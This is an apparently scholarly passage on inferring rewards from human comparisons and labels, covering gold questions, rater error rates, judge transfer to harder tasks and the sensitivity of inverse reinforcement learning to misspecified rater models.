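Suppose again that every rater gives a program an undeserved bonus for tidy comments. If the same raters also provide the threshold labels, the program passes the thresholds too often, by exactly the amount we would expect from its wins in comparisons. The two kinds of data therefore agree, and the bonus becomes part of the mean.

Thresholds can expose a bias that occurs only in comparisons. If two programs have the same mean based on their threshold labels, but raters pick whichever is on the left 60% of the time, position must be influencing the raters' choices.

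Response times don't reveal the bonus for comments either, because a rater misled by tidy comments may pick the program quickly, which looks like a strong preference. Response times can give a hint when a rater leans towards one option before weighing the evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, such a rater starts closer to one barrier and reaches it sooner, while a reward gap alone makes both choices equally fast on average. But differences in taste can also produce unequal speeds, as in the population where a quarter of raters strongly preferred y.

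In three-way data, a bonus that is the same for all raters again becomes part of the mean. If comments sway some raters more than others, the values of commented programs vary together across raters, and the analyst can detect the correlation. It shows that raters respond differently to something these programs have in common, but not whether that feature deserves any reward. The analyst could expose the bonus by replacing the raters' threshold labels with the results of running the programs, which don't depend on anyone's impression of the code.

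## Assumptions about raters: known answers and near-rationality

An analyst who knows the right answers for some items, for instance from running the programs, can test the raters on those items and use the results to interpret their answers on the rest. Without known answers, the analyst can instead assume that raters choose nearly as well as possible, or that they go wrong only in a few known ways.

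### What gold questions identify

To estimate β from gold questions, the analyst needs to know how much better one option is. Knowing only which option is better would determine the sign of β but not its size. Suppose two programs differ in reward by 2, measured in tests passed, and a rater picks the better one 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1, so β is 0.5. If the same rater, shown another pair, picks program A over program B 62% of the time, the log-odds of 0.5 imply that A is better by 1. The gold pair gives both the unit and the sign, which a single rater's comparisons can't determine alone.

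To estimate a confusion matrix, it is enough to know the right labels. Suppose a rater approves 90% of the gold programs that work and 20% of those that fail. In a new batch, the rater approves 55%. If w is the share of working programs in the batch, then 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.55, so w is 50%. In general,

w = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1),

where p is the share of programs the rater approves, s is the *sensitivity*, the share of working programs the rater approves, and t is the *specificity*, the share of faulty programs the rater rejects. This works with one rater, and even with a rater who is usually wrong, but not with one who guesses, because s + t − 1 is then zero. Measures of consistency can't replace the gold labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a reliability coefficient need not rank judges by accuracy, because clustered errors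 can raise it.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 for a worker who gives 400. For a rater with β = 1, an estimate of β from 20 answers has a standard error of at least 0.34. The error is that low only when the pairs have a gap of about 2.4, at which the rater is right 92% of the time. With a gap of 5, the rater almost never errs, and the standard error rises to 0.55.

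Preference data seldom come with right answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have answers that are certain and resemble the other questions in format and distribution. As gold questions, they use the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these gold questions separated careful from careless work better than questions that told people which option to select.

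The two criteria conflict because the pairs with the most certain answers tend to be easier than the rest. This is harmless if β is the same on all pairs, since the rater model already allows for larger gaps. If β is lower on close pairs, the gold questions overestimate it for those pairs. Confident agreement with a reward model also doesn't guarantee a right answer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if fallible people supply the labels, a judge's estimated error rates measure its agreement with those people, not its correctness. The analyst can correct for this if the people's error rates are known and, given the truth, their errors are independent of the judge's.

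### When competence falls on the unchecked items

Suppose the new batch is harder than the gold programs, and the rater approves 80% of its working programs and 40% of its faulty ones. An approval rate of 55% then means 37.5% of the programs work, but the analyst still calculates 50%. The analyst also believes an approved program has an 82% chance of working, when the true chance is 55%.

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) derive the error in the estimated share that remains with unlimited data:

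error = [w(s′ − s) + (1 − w)(t − t′)] / (s + t − 1).

Here w is the true share, and s′ and t′ are the sensitivity and specificity on the unchecked items. In the example, the error is (−0.0375 + 0.125) / 0.7, or 12.5 percentage points. The two terms can also cancel. If half of the programs work and sensitivity and specificity both fall by 0.1, the estimate stays correct even though the rater has become less accurate.

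For comparisons, the inferred gap is the true gap times β′/β, where β is the rater's value on the gold pairs and β′ is the value on the unchecked pairs. If β is 0.5 and β′ is 0.25, a gap of 2 looks like a gap of 1. This doesn't change the ranking of the unchecked options, but it distorts any sum over checked and unchecked tasks, as in the earlier example of code and poems. A negative β′ reverses the inferred ranking of the unchecked options.

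The *transfer assumption* for labels is therefore that, for every answer and every true label,

P(answer | true label, unchecked item) = P(answer | true label, checked item).

For comparisons, the assumption is that β′ = β. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise requires a judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay stable between calibration and use.

Ameur and colleagues also give a weaker version, which requires the equality only between items with the same observable features, such as length and type of task. The analyst corrects each group of items separately and then averages the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets error rates differ between groups of outputs. This requires gold questions with both labels in every group, and the number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. In a simulation with 48 groups,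 600 gold labels gave adequate coverage for only 21% of the items, and 4,800 gave it for 80%.

If gold questions cover only some of the groups, the share of successes is partially identifiable. In one example from Ameur and colleagues, successes in the covered groups make up 44.5% of all items, and another 20% of items lie in uncovered groups, so the total share could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true share was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short items gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

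### Does competence carry over to harder questions?

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns AI judges, and most of it counts against simple transfer. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed AI agents on web tasks. The judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48% among the longest. Longer runs may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

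In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours checking 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to recent competition problems in mathematics. One specialised verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 37.3 on these problems, down from 78.3 on an easier benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. Some models fell from above 60 to below 20, mainly because they accepted nearly every step. But the strongest model, GPT-5, averaged 87% accuracy across correct and incorrect steps.

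Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that wrote the solution. On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they caught, but they caught fewer when a stronger model had written the solution. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematical solutions but 17% of a strong model's. Testing a judge on gold questions made from a weak model's mistakes therefore overstates how well it will catch a strong model's.

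Skill at solving problems is not a dependable substitute for gold questions either. In the same experiments, it predicted judging accuracy on problems of medium difficulty, with correlations above 0.9. But on hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% however skilled the judge was, and in the other subjects it barely improved with skill.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how such changes affect a correction. Three judges assessed patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 software issues, with test results as the reference. On the same issues, the judges accepted more faulty patches from more capable agents. When Li used error rates measured on one version of an agent to correct the score of the next, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The division by s + t − 1 explains much of this increase.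 A judge that accepts 87% of working patches and 66% of faulty ones, roughly as GPT-5 mini did, has a denominator of 0.21, and dividing by it magnifies the effect of any change in the judge's error rates almost five times.

An analyst can't assume that competence falls with difficulty, either. Li found that judges were better at rejecting faulty patches for issues that many other agents had solved. On web tasks the pattern was reversed. Judges accepted 12% of failed runs on tasks no other agent had solved, and 23 to 26% on tasks at least one had solved. People's sense of difficulty may not help much, since *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) finds only partial overlap between the cases that are hard for people and those that are hard for AI judges.

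There is some evidence, however, that knowing what to look for can carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. *AdaPRA* (2026) tests an AI supervisor that checks an agent's data-science work against a list of common failures. A list drawn up on easy tasks, most of them about tables, improved results by 6.5 percentage points on easy tasks and 6.3 points on hard ones, which included images, audio and molecular data. This doesn't show that the supervisor's error rates stayed the same on the hard tasks.

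All these studies needed a reference answer for the hard items too. If checking is possible but expensive, the best remedy is to draw the gold questions at random from the items of interest, because the analyst then doesn't have to assume that error rates transfer from one set of items to the other. Ameur and colleagues simulated a ranking of four agents. Correcting with a single pair of error rates was off by up to 24.5 points and never produced the right order in 250 simulation runs, while checking a random sample of each agent's runs kept the average error below 0.3 points.

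This remedy isn't available if nobody can check the hard items. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI system's safety. Developers could train and test on easier tasks, but they would then have to predict how performance generalises to the hard ones, because they can't measure it there.

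### Learning the planner from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning can use known rewards in a similar way. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner instead of assuming a particular bias. They needed further assumptions because any reward fits behaviour under some planner. Throughout, they made a transfer assumption for planners, that a person plans in the same way in similar environments.

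In one version, the analyst knows the rewards in some tasks, and the network learns from these tasks how the person turns rewards into actions. The analyst then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. In the other version, the analyst knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. The analyst first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

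Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some agents looked only a few steps ahead. Others overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Others gave too much weight to immediate rewards, including naive agents that didn't foresee their own temptation and sophisticated ones that took detours to avoid it. Adding an unbiased agent and a noisy version of each type made 12 agents in total. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the first version knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the greatest possible reward that perfect planning for the inferred reward would earn.

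| Method | Average of 12 agents | Unbiased agent | Unbiased agent with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, agent assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, agent assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
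| Exact planner, agent assumed optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, but only with known rewards or a near-optimal start. Without these, nothing distinguishes an agent that seeks a reward from one that avoids the opposite reward. Yet the version that had neither, and failed, predicted behaviour best, which illustrates Christiano's warning about prediction. On new grids with the same rewards, that version predicted 72% of the unbiased agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version with a near-optimal start.

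Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. For the unbiased agent, an exact planner reached 98%, about ten points more than the learned planners, and they conclude that using a neural network loses more than learning the bias gains. The exact planner did very badly with some noisy agents, but it beat both learned planners for every biased agent without noise, even though it wrongly assumed that the agent was optimal. Shah and colleagues suspect that finding the best square is nearly enough in these grids, and most biased agents still reach it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about biases that lead people to the wrong goal.

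They also warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and they recommend a compromise between flexible learning and knowledge of particular human biases. Some later work models one kind of departure at a time. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's answers are likely to match the rater's true values, and the resulting reward models give more weight to factual accuracy. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) aims to separate goals from beliefs, as do Lang and colleagues' models of raters who see only part of a run.

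### A short list of possible biases

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already tried to infer an agent's preferences together with its biases, assuming that the biases came from a short list. The agents in their model may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and may discount the future *hyperbolically*. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

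A simplified case shows why a named bias helps. A person repeatedly chooses between a donut after d minutes and a meal at a vegetarian café one minute later. With logistic noise, the log-odds of choosing the café are

β[v / (1 + k(d + 1)) − u / (1 + kd)],

where v is the value of the café and u that of the donut. Suppose the person chooses the café 27% of the time if the donut is available at once, 58% if it is a minute away, and 62% if it is three minutes away. These rates correspond to log-odds of −1, 1/3 and 1/2. The only solution with a positive k is k = 1, βv = 10 and βu = 6. The café is therefore worth two thirds more than the donut, although the person usually takes a donut that is within reach.

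The same bias has to explain the choices at every delay, so each new delay adds an equation but no unknown. The model predicts that the café also wins 62% of the time at two minutes, and a very different rate would refute it. If the bias could differ freely at each delay, any values would fit. Even with the formula, the choices don't determine the unit or the sign of the values. Evans and colleagues fix the sign by allowing only noise levels between random choice and perfect maximisation.

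With few observations, a short list can still leave several explanations. Someone who takes a long detour to the café may be avoiding the donut shop on the direct route, or may have been heading for a noodle shop they didn't know was closed. In another example, a person goes to a donut shop twice and to the café once. The model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because their route there suggests they were trying to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed. Evans and colleagues take this as support, but with a margin of error of 7 points, the result is compatible with an even split. Human judgements also show only which explanation seems plausible, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

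A list of biases that omits the real one can mislead. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An analyst whose list contains only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. The list also contains a normative assumption, because the formula for the donut treats impatience as an error. Treating impatience as part of what the person values would predict the same choices.

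### How strong the assumptions are

| Assumption | What it adds | What could show it to be false | What preference data can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters beat chance on average | The sign of the rewards or labels | Gold questions that raters mostly get wrong | Whether all the rewards and all the raters are reversed |
| Raters are nearly rational | The sign, and a limit on how costly errors can be | Costly choices in tasks with known rewards | Whether a consistent habit is a taste or an error |
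| Errors come from a known family of biases | The size of each bias and the relative rewards, if the choices are varied enough | Choice rates that no bias on the list can produce | Whether an unlisted bias is passing for a taste |
| Known answers, with transfer | Error rates and the sign; also the unit, if reward gaps are known | Checks on a random sample of the other items | Competence on items that nobody can check |

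Near-rationality is stronger than the assumption that raters beat chance, because a rater can be right 55% of the time and still often choose a much worse option. The other two assumptions can't be ranked by strength in the same way. A family of biases can include severe ones, and gold questions don't require raters to be competent at all, since the analyst can see which raters are usually wrong and reverse their answers.

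The assumptions also differ in what happens when they are false. If raters are worse than chance on average, the inferred ranking is reversed. If a rater's competence differs slightly between checked and unchecked items, the error is usually small unless the rater is close to guessing. The weakest assumption, that raters are better than chance on average, is also the easiest to check. About 15 gold answers are enough to tell a rater who is right 70% of the time from one who is wrong 70% of the time, with a 5% chance of error. Estimating a β of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 takes at least 57 gold answers.

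## What happens when the assumed rater model is slightly wrong

Every rater model is an approximation, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. With a wrong rater model, the analysis may return a single, false reward, and more data only make the analyst more confident in it. Ambiguity is a different problem, because the analyst can discover that several rewards fit the data.

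Suppose program A is better than program B by 0.05, β is 1, and raters lean slightly towards B, by 0.1. A then wins 48.75% of the time. With 100,000 answers, an analyst who ignores the lean estimates that B is better by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.006. The estimated gap is off by only 0.1, but the ranking is reversed. Researchers disagree about how serious such errors are, partly because some measure the error in the estimated gap and others measure whether the ranking is right.

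### How far off the numbers can be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies an analyst who watches a person act and infers θ, the numbers that determine the person's reward. The analyst chooses the value θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed model. The true value θ* is the one that makes those actions most probable under the person's real decision rule. The reward error is the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², and the model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real rule and the assumed model.

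Their first theorem is discouraging. Take any assumed model, any data set and any positive number ε, however small. If actions are continuous, like the position of a slider, there is a real decision rule that differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every reward, but for which

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ).

This holds even if the observed actions are the ones the person was most likely to take. The proof picks a θ* far from θ̃ and assumes the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for every reward except θ*. A person with reward θ* is unusually likely to choose actions within a tiny interval around each action in the data. This hardly changes overall behaviour, but it makes the data more likely under θ* than under any other reward.

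In one of their examples, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes high numbers more rewarding. The analyst sees the action 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But people with θ below 0.001 favour a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion, so the analyst should infer that θ is close to 0. If the interval is a trillionth wide, these people depart from the model in fewer than one choice in 1,000.

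Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to match the exact actions in the data. The construction also doesn't carry over to ordinary comparisons, because they have only two possible answers and so no tiny interval that could contain a large change. If the divergence is below 0.0001, the probability of either answer is off by at most 0.7 percentage points.

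The second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that the decision rules are *strongly log-concave*, which means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence is averaged over the states the person visits and needs to be small only at the true reward.

With unlimited data, θ̃ gives the data the highest average log-probability under the assumed model, so the curvature implies that θ* scores lower by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². No parameter setting lets the assumed model predict the data better than the real rule does, so this gap is at most the divergence between the real rule and the assumed model at θ*. Therefore ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most 2/c times that divergence.

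For a single pair in the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, θ is the reward gap and the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option. The curvature is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. The factor 2/c is therefore about 10 if no gap exceeds 1, and about 800 if gaps can reach 6.

Occasional random answers have little effect on the inferred gap between close options, but they make large gaps look much smaller. Suppose a rater follows the assumed model except for answering at random 2% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know this infers a gap of 0.98 when the true gap is 1, but a gap of 4.4 when the true gap is 6. The inferred gap can't exceed 4.6, because even a terrible option wins 1% of the time.

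Log-concavity rules out actions that become less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues find this natural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. But they give a counterexample in a small grid where going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who keeps going up may have a θ of 1 or 9, and a slight change in the model can switch the estimate from one to the other.

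Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one value of θ fits the data best. They call this a strong assumption, but they treat ambiguity, where several values fit equally well, as a separate question.

Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

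2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)].

With four actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, this limit is 8.9. By comparison, mistaking a 73% preference for an even split gives a divergence of only 0.11.

Their experiments suggest that errors are usually much smaller than the worst case. In three simulated grids, an agent could go to a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer square worth 1, and 30% of its moves went off course. The agents either underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, the unknown was the pad's position. Some simulated pilots misjudged their engines and others were still learning to fly. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence.

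Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads that were to one side. A neural network learned to imitate their pooled play, and the analyst's model was a mixture of this network and a near-optimal pilot. The error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps as the network's share of the mixture rose. This is good evidence for tasks of this kind, but each experiment had only one unknown number within a known range, which made it hard for a very different reward to explain the same behaviour.

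### Which mistakes change the ranking

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. Let g be the real rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and f the rule that the analyst assumes. A person with reward R* shows the behaviour g(R*), and with unlimited data the analyst finds a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The assumed rule f is *robust to misspecification* with g if four conditions hold:

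- Whenever f(R_H) = g(R*), the rewards R_H and R* are equivalent for the analyst's purpose.
- f can produce every behaviour that g can produce.
- f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct.
- f and g are different rules.

Two rewards may count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes are harmless for three common models, assuming the analyst knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

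| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the ranking of all policies | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None |
| The agent has logistic noise | A wrong positive β | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance |
| The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | A wrong weight on the bonus | Some, but they have no simple description |

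Assuming the wrong positive β is harmless here because it only rescales the rewards. Any other departure from logistic noise changes the ranking of policies for at least one possible reward.

Comparisons often violate the second condition. In Xing's example, B and C are easier to compare than the other pairs, and no R_H reproduces the choice rates exactly under the Bradley-Terry model.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate still expected nearly correct values to lead to a similar reward, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

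Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two rewards by first removing everything that never affects the ranking of policies, including potential shaping and scale, and then taking half the distance between the results. This gives 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for opposite rewards. Optimising one reward in place of the other loses little, even in the worst case, if and only if the difference is small.

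They prove that if the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. The same is true of any difference in the transition probabilities. An error of 0.5 is large, as it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards.

The earlier debugging example shows how a tiny error can have such an effect. Suppose an agent that always acts optimally earns 0 for diagnosing a program and 10 for fixing it, and its discount factor is 0.9. The analyst sees it repair programs but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. Under that assumption, potential shaping with γ = 0.91 doesn't change the predicted behaviour. With a potential of −4,000 for "diagnosed", the rewards become −3,640 for diagnosing and 4,010 for fixing. At 0.91, the whole repair is worth −3,640 + 0.91 × 4,010 = 9.1, the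 same as before shaping. At the true discount factor of 0.9, it is worth −31, so a system trained on this reward would leave the program broken.

Slightly wrong transition probabilities can cause the same problem. In the earlier example, an action has two equally likely outcomes with an average value of 5. If the analyst believes the chances are 51% and 49%, values of 495 and −505 fit the behaviour, because they average 5 under that belief. Under the true chances, they average −5.

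Both examples use rewards far larger than the ones they replace, and an analyst may have good reason to exclude such rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledged in the 2023 paper that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, if only one transition earns any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. The longer 2024 paper argues that restricting only the true reward, or only the rewards the learning method tends to choose, isn't enough.

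The proofs also require that potential shaping or changes to an action's possible outcomes cannot be detected from behaviour. As an earlier section showed, both can be detected from comparisons of fragments with known logistic noise. Comparisons of single answers to a prompt involve no discounting if the conversation ends there. The results are therefore a greater concern when inferring rewards from demonstrations than for most preference data on language models.

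### Why the two analyses reach different conclusions

Skalse and Abate also consider small departures of any kind from the model. They prove that if the assumed rule is continuous, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to an error of almost 1. For example, a rater with β = 1 who values A above B by 0.001 picks A 50.025% of the time, and a rater with the opposite preference picks A 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error in the model is enough to mistake one for the other.

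This mistake reverses the inferred ranking, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. On Hong and colleagues' scale, the squared error is only 0.000004. A wrong β can cause a large squared error but leaves the ranking intact.

Skalse and Abate concede that the proof about arbitrary changes depends on rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely. If the options hardly differ in value, getting their order wrong also loses little value in absolute terms. The mistake matters more if the rewards look small only because the rater is unreliable.

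The results about discount factors seem to conflict more directly. Hong and colleagues show that the damage is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate say that any error can be disastrous. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity and a unique best-fitting reward, which rules out potential shaping. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour, so the log-probability of each action is flat in that direction and c is zero. In Hong and colleagues' grids, an analyst could never infer a reward of −3,640 for an intermediate step, because the only unknown was the value of the goal.

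Skalse and Abate object that real data seldom single out one reward and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. These are fair objections to relying on the bound without checking its conditions. But Skalse and Abate's guarantees have to hold for every possible reward, including very contrived ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured features and the data determine every weight, Hong and colleagues' result is probably the better guide. A neural network that can assign any reward to any step is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting.

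### Unmodelled biases and unseen options

Larger errors in the rater model can make an analyst's estimate worse than it was before seeing any data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents that overestimated their control over random events, were too optimistic, weighed losses more heavily than gains, or were short-sighted. They compared what an analyst learns with the right and the wrong model. When the analyst treated biased agents as merely noisy, the resulting estimate could be worse than the initial guess.

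For example, program A is better than program B by 1, but the raters who favour commented code have a lean of 1.5 towards B, so A wins only 38 of 100 comparisons. Suppose an analyst assumes β = 1 with no lean, and starts out thinking it equally likely that A or B is better by 1. After the 100 answers, this analyst puts the probability that A is better at about 1 in 26 billion. An analyst who knows about the lean becomes almost certain that A is better.

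Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour when the analyst models the bias correctly. In small random tasks with 64 candidate rewards, every type of bias except the one about gains and losses improved inference at some strength, given enough data. In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals the preference. This extends the earlier point that noise can reveal the size of a reward gap.

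An approximate model of the bias can be enough. Analysts who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than those who assumed only noise. These results come from simulations, where the true reward and the bias are known. With real people, the analyst first has to find out which bias they have.

The analyst can also be wrong about the options a person chose from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) find that some of these errors do no harm on average, but others lead the analyst to infer the opposite of the truth.

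Suppose a rater with β = 1 prefers short programs, and the reward falls by 1 for every hundred lines. Given a choice between programs of 200 and 300 lines, the rater picks the shorter one 73% of the time. The log records how often the rater picked the 200-line program but not the length of the alternative, which the analyst wrongly assumes was 100 lines. The rater then seems to pick the longer program 73% of the time, so the analyst infers that the reward rises by 1 for every hundred lines. This is the opposite of the rater's actual preference, yet the model fits the data perfectly.

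This mistake is more likely with demonstrations, edits and approval buttons, where the analyst has to guess what else the person considered, than with ordinary preference data, which record both options. It can still occur in comparisons if a rater never scrolls to the end of one answer and judges only the part on the screen. The effect is then similar to the incomplete logs discussed earlier, where raters misjudge what happened.

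### When no Bradley-Terry reward fits

In many of these examples, the wrong model fits the data perfectly. Comparisons can also follow a pattern that no Bradley-Terry rewards produce, but the usual training procedure returns rewards anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what these rewards represent. With unlimited data, the procedure finds the rewards that minimise

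Σ w_ij × D(P_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)),

where the sum runs over all pairs, P_ij is the true rate at which i beats j, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted rates, and w_ij is the share of comparisons that involve the pair.

If some set of rewards fits all the rates, every divergence is zero, so the weights don't matter as long as every pair occurs. If no rewards fit, the result depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. In Xing's example, the true order is A, B, C, but with equally many answers on each pair, the model puts B slightly ahead of A. If raters compare A with B five times as often as the other pairs, A gets a reward of about 1.2, B about 0.9, and C 0. The top two programs swap places even though the raters answer each question as before, so the fitted rewards an analyst reports partly reflect a decision about which pairs to show.

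Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on simulated data with 16 items. They altered the choice rates so that no Bradley-Terry rewards fitted them exactly, but kept the best-fitting rewards the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about equally close to the best-fitting ones under both sets of rates. But the predicted choice rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the altered rates, compared with 2.8 points with the original ones. Stable reward estimates are therefore not evidence that the model is right. Comparing predicted and observed rates for each pair can reveal this kind of error if each pair has enough answers.

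How developers construct the pairs can also be a warning sign. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry rewards exist if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are statistically independent, as when they come from separate pools of good and bad responses. A response's reward is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A response that makes up 3% of the winners and 1% of the losers gets a reward of 1.1. This reward measures how the pools differ, so it reflects what people value only if the pools differ in what people value.

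Independence fails when developers create the winner by editing the loser, for instance by correcting a bug. Pukdee and colleagues advise caution with such data, although Bradley-Terry rewards may still exist. If raters compare each faulty program only with its own corrected version, the model can fit every pair separately. But no chain of comparisons links one pair to another, so the rewards can't show which of two corrected programs is better.
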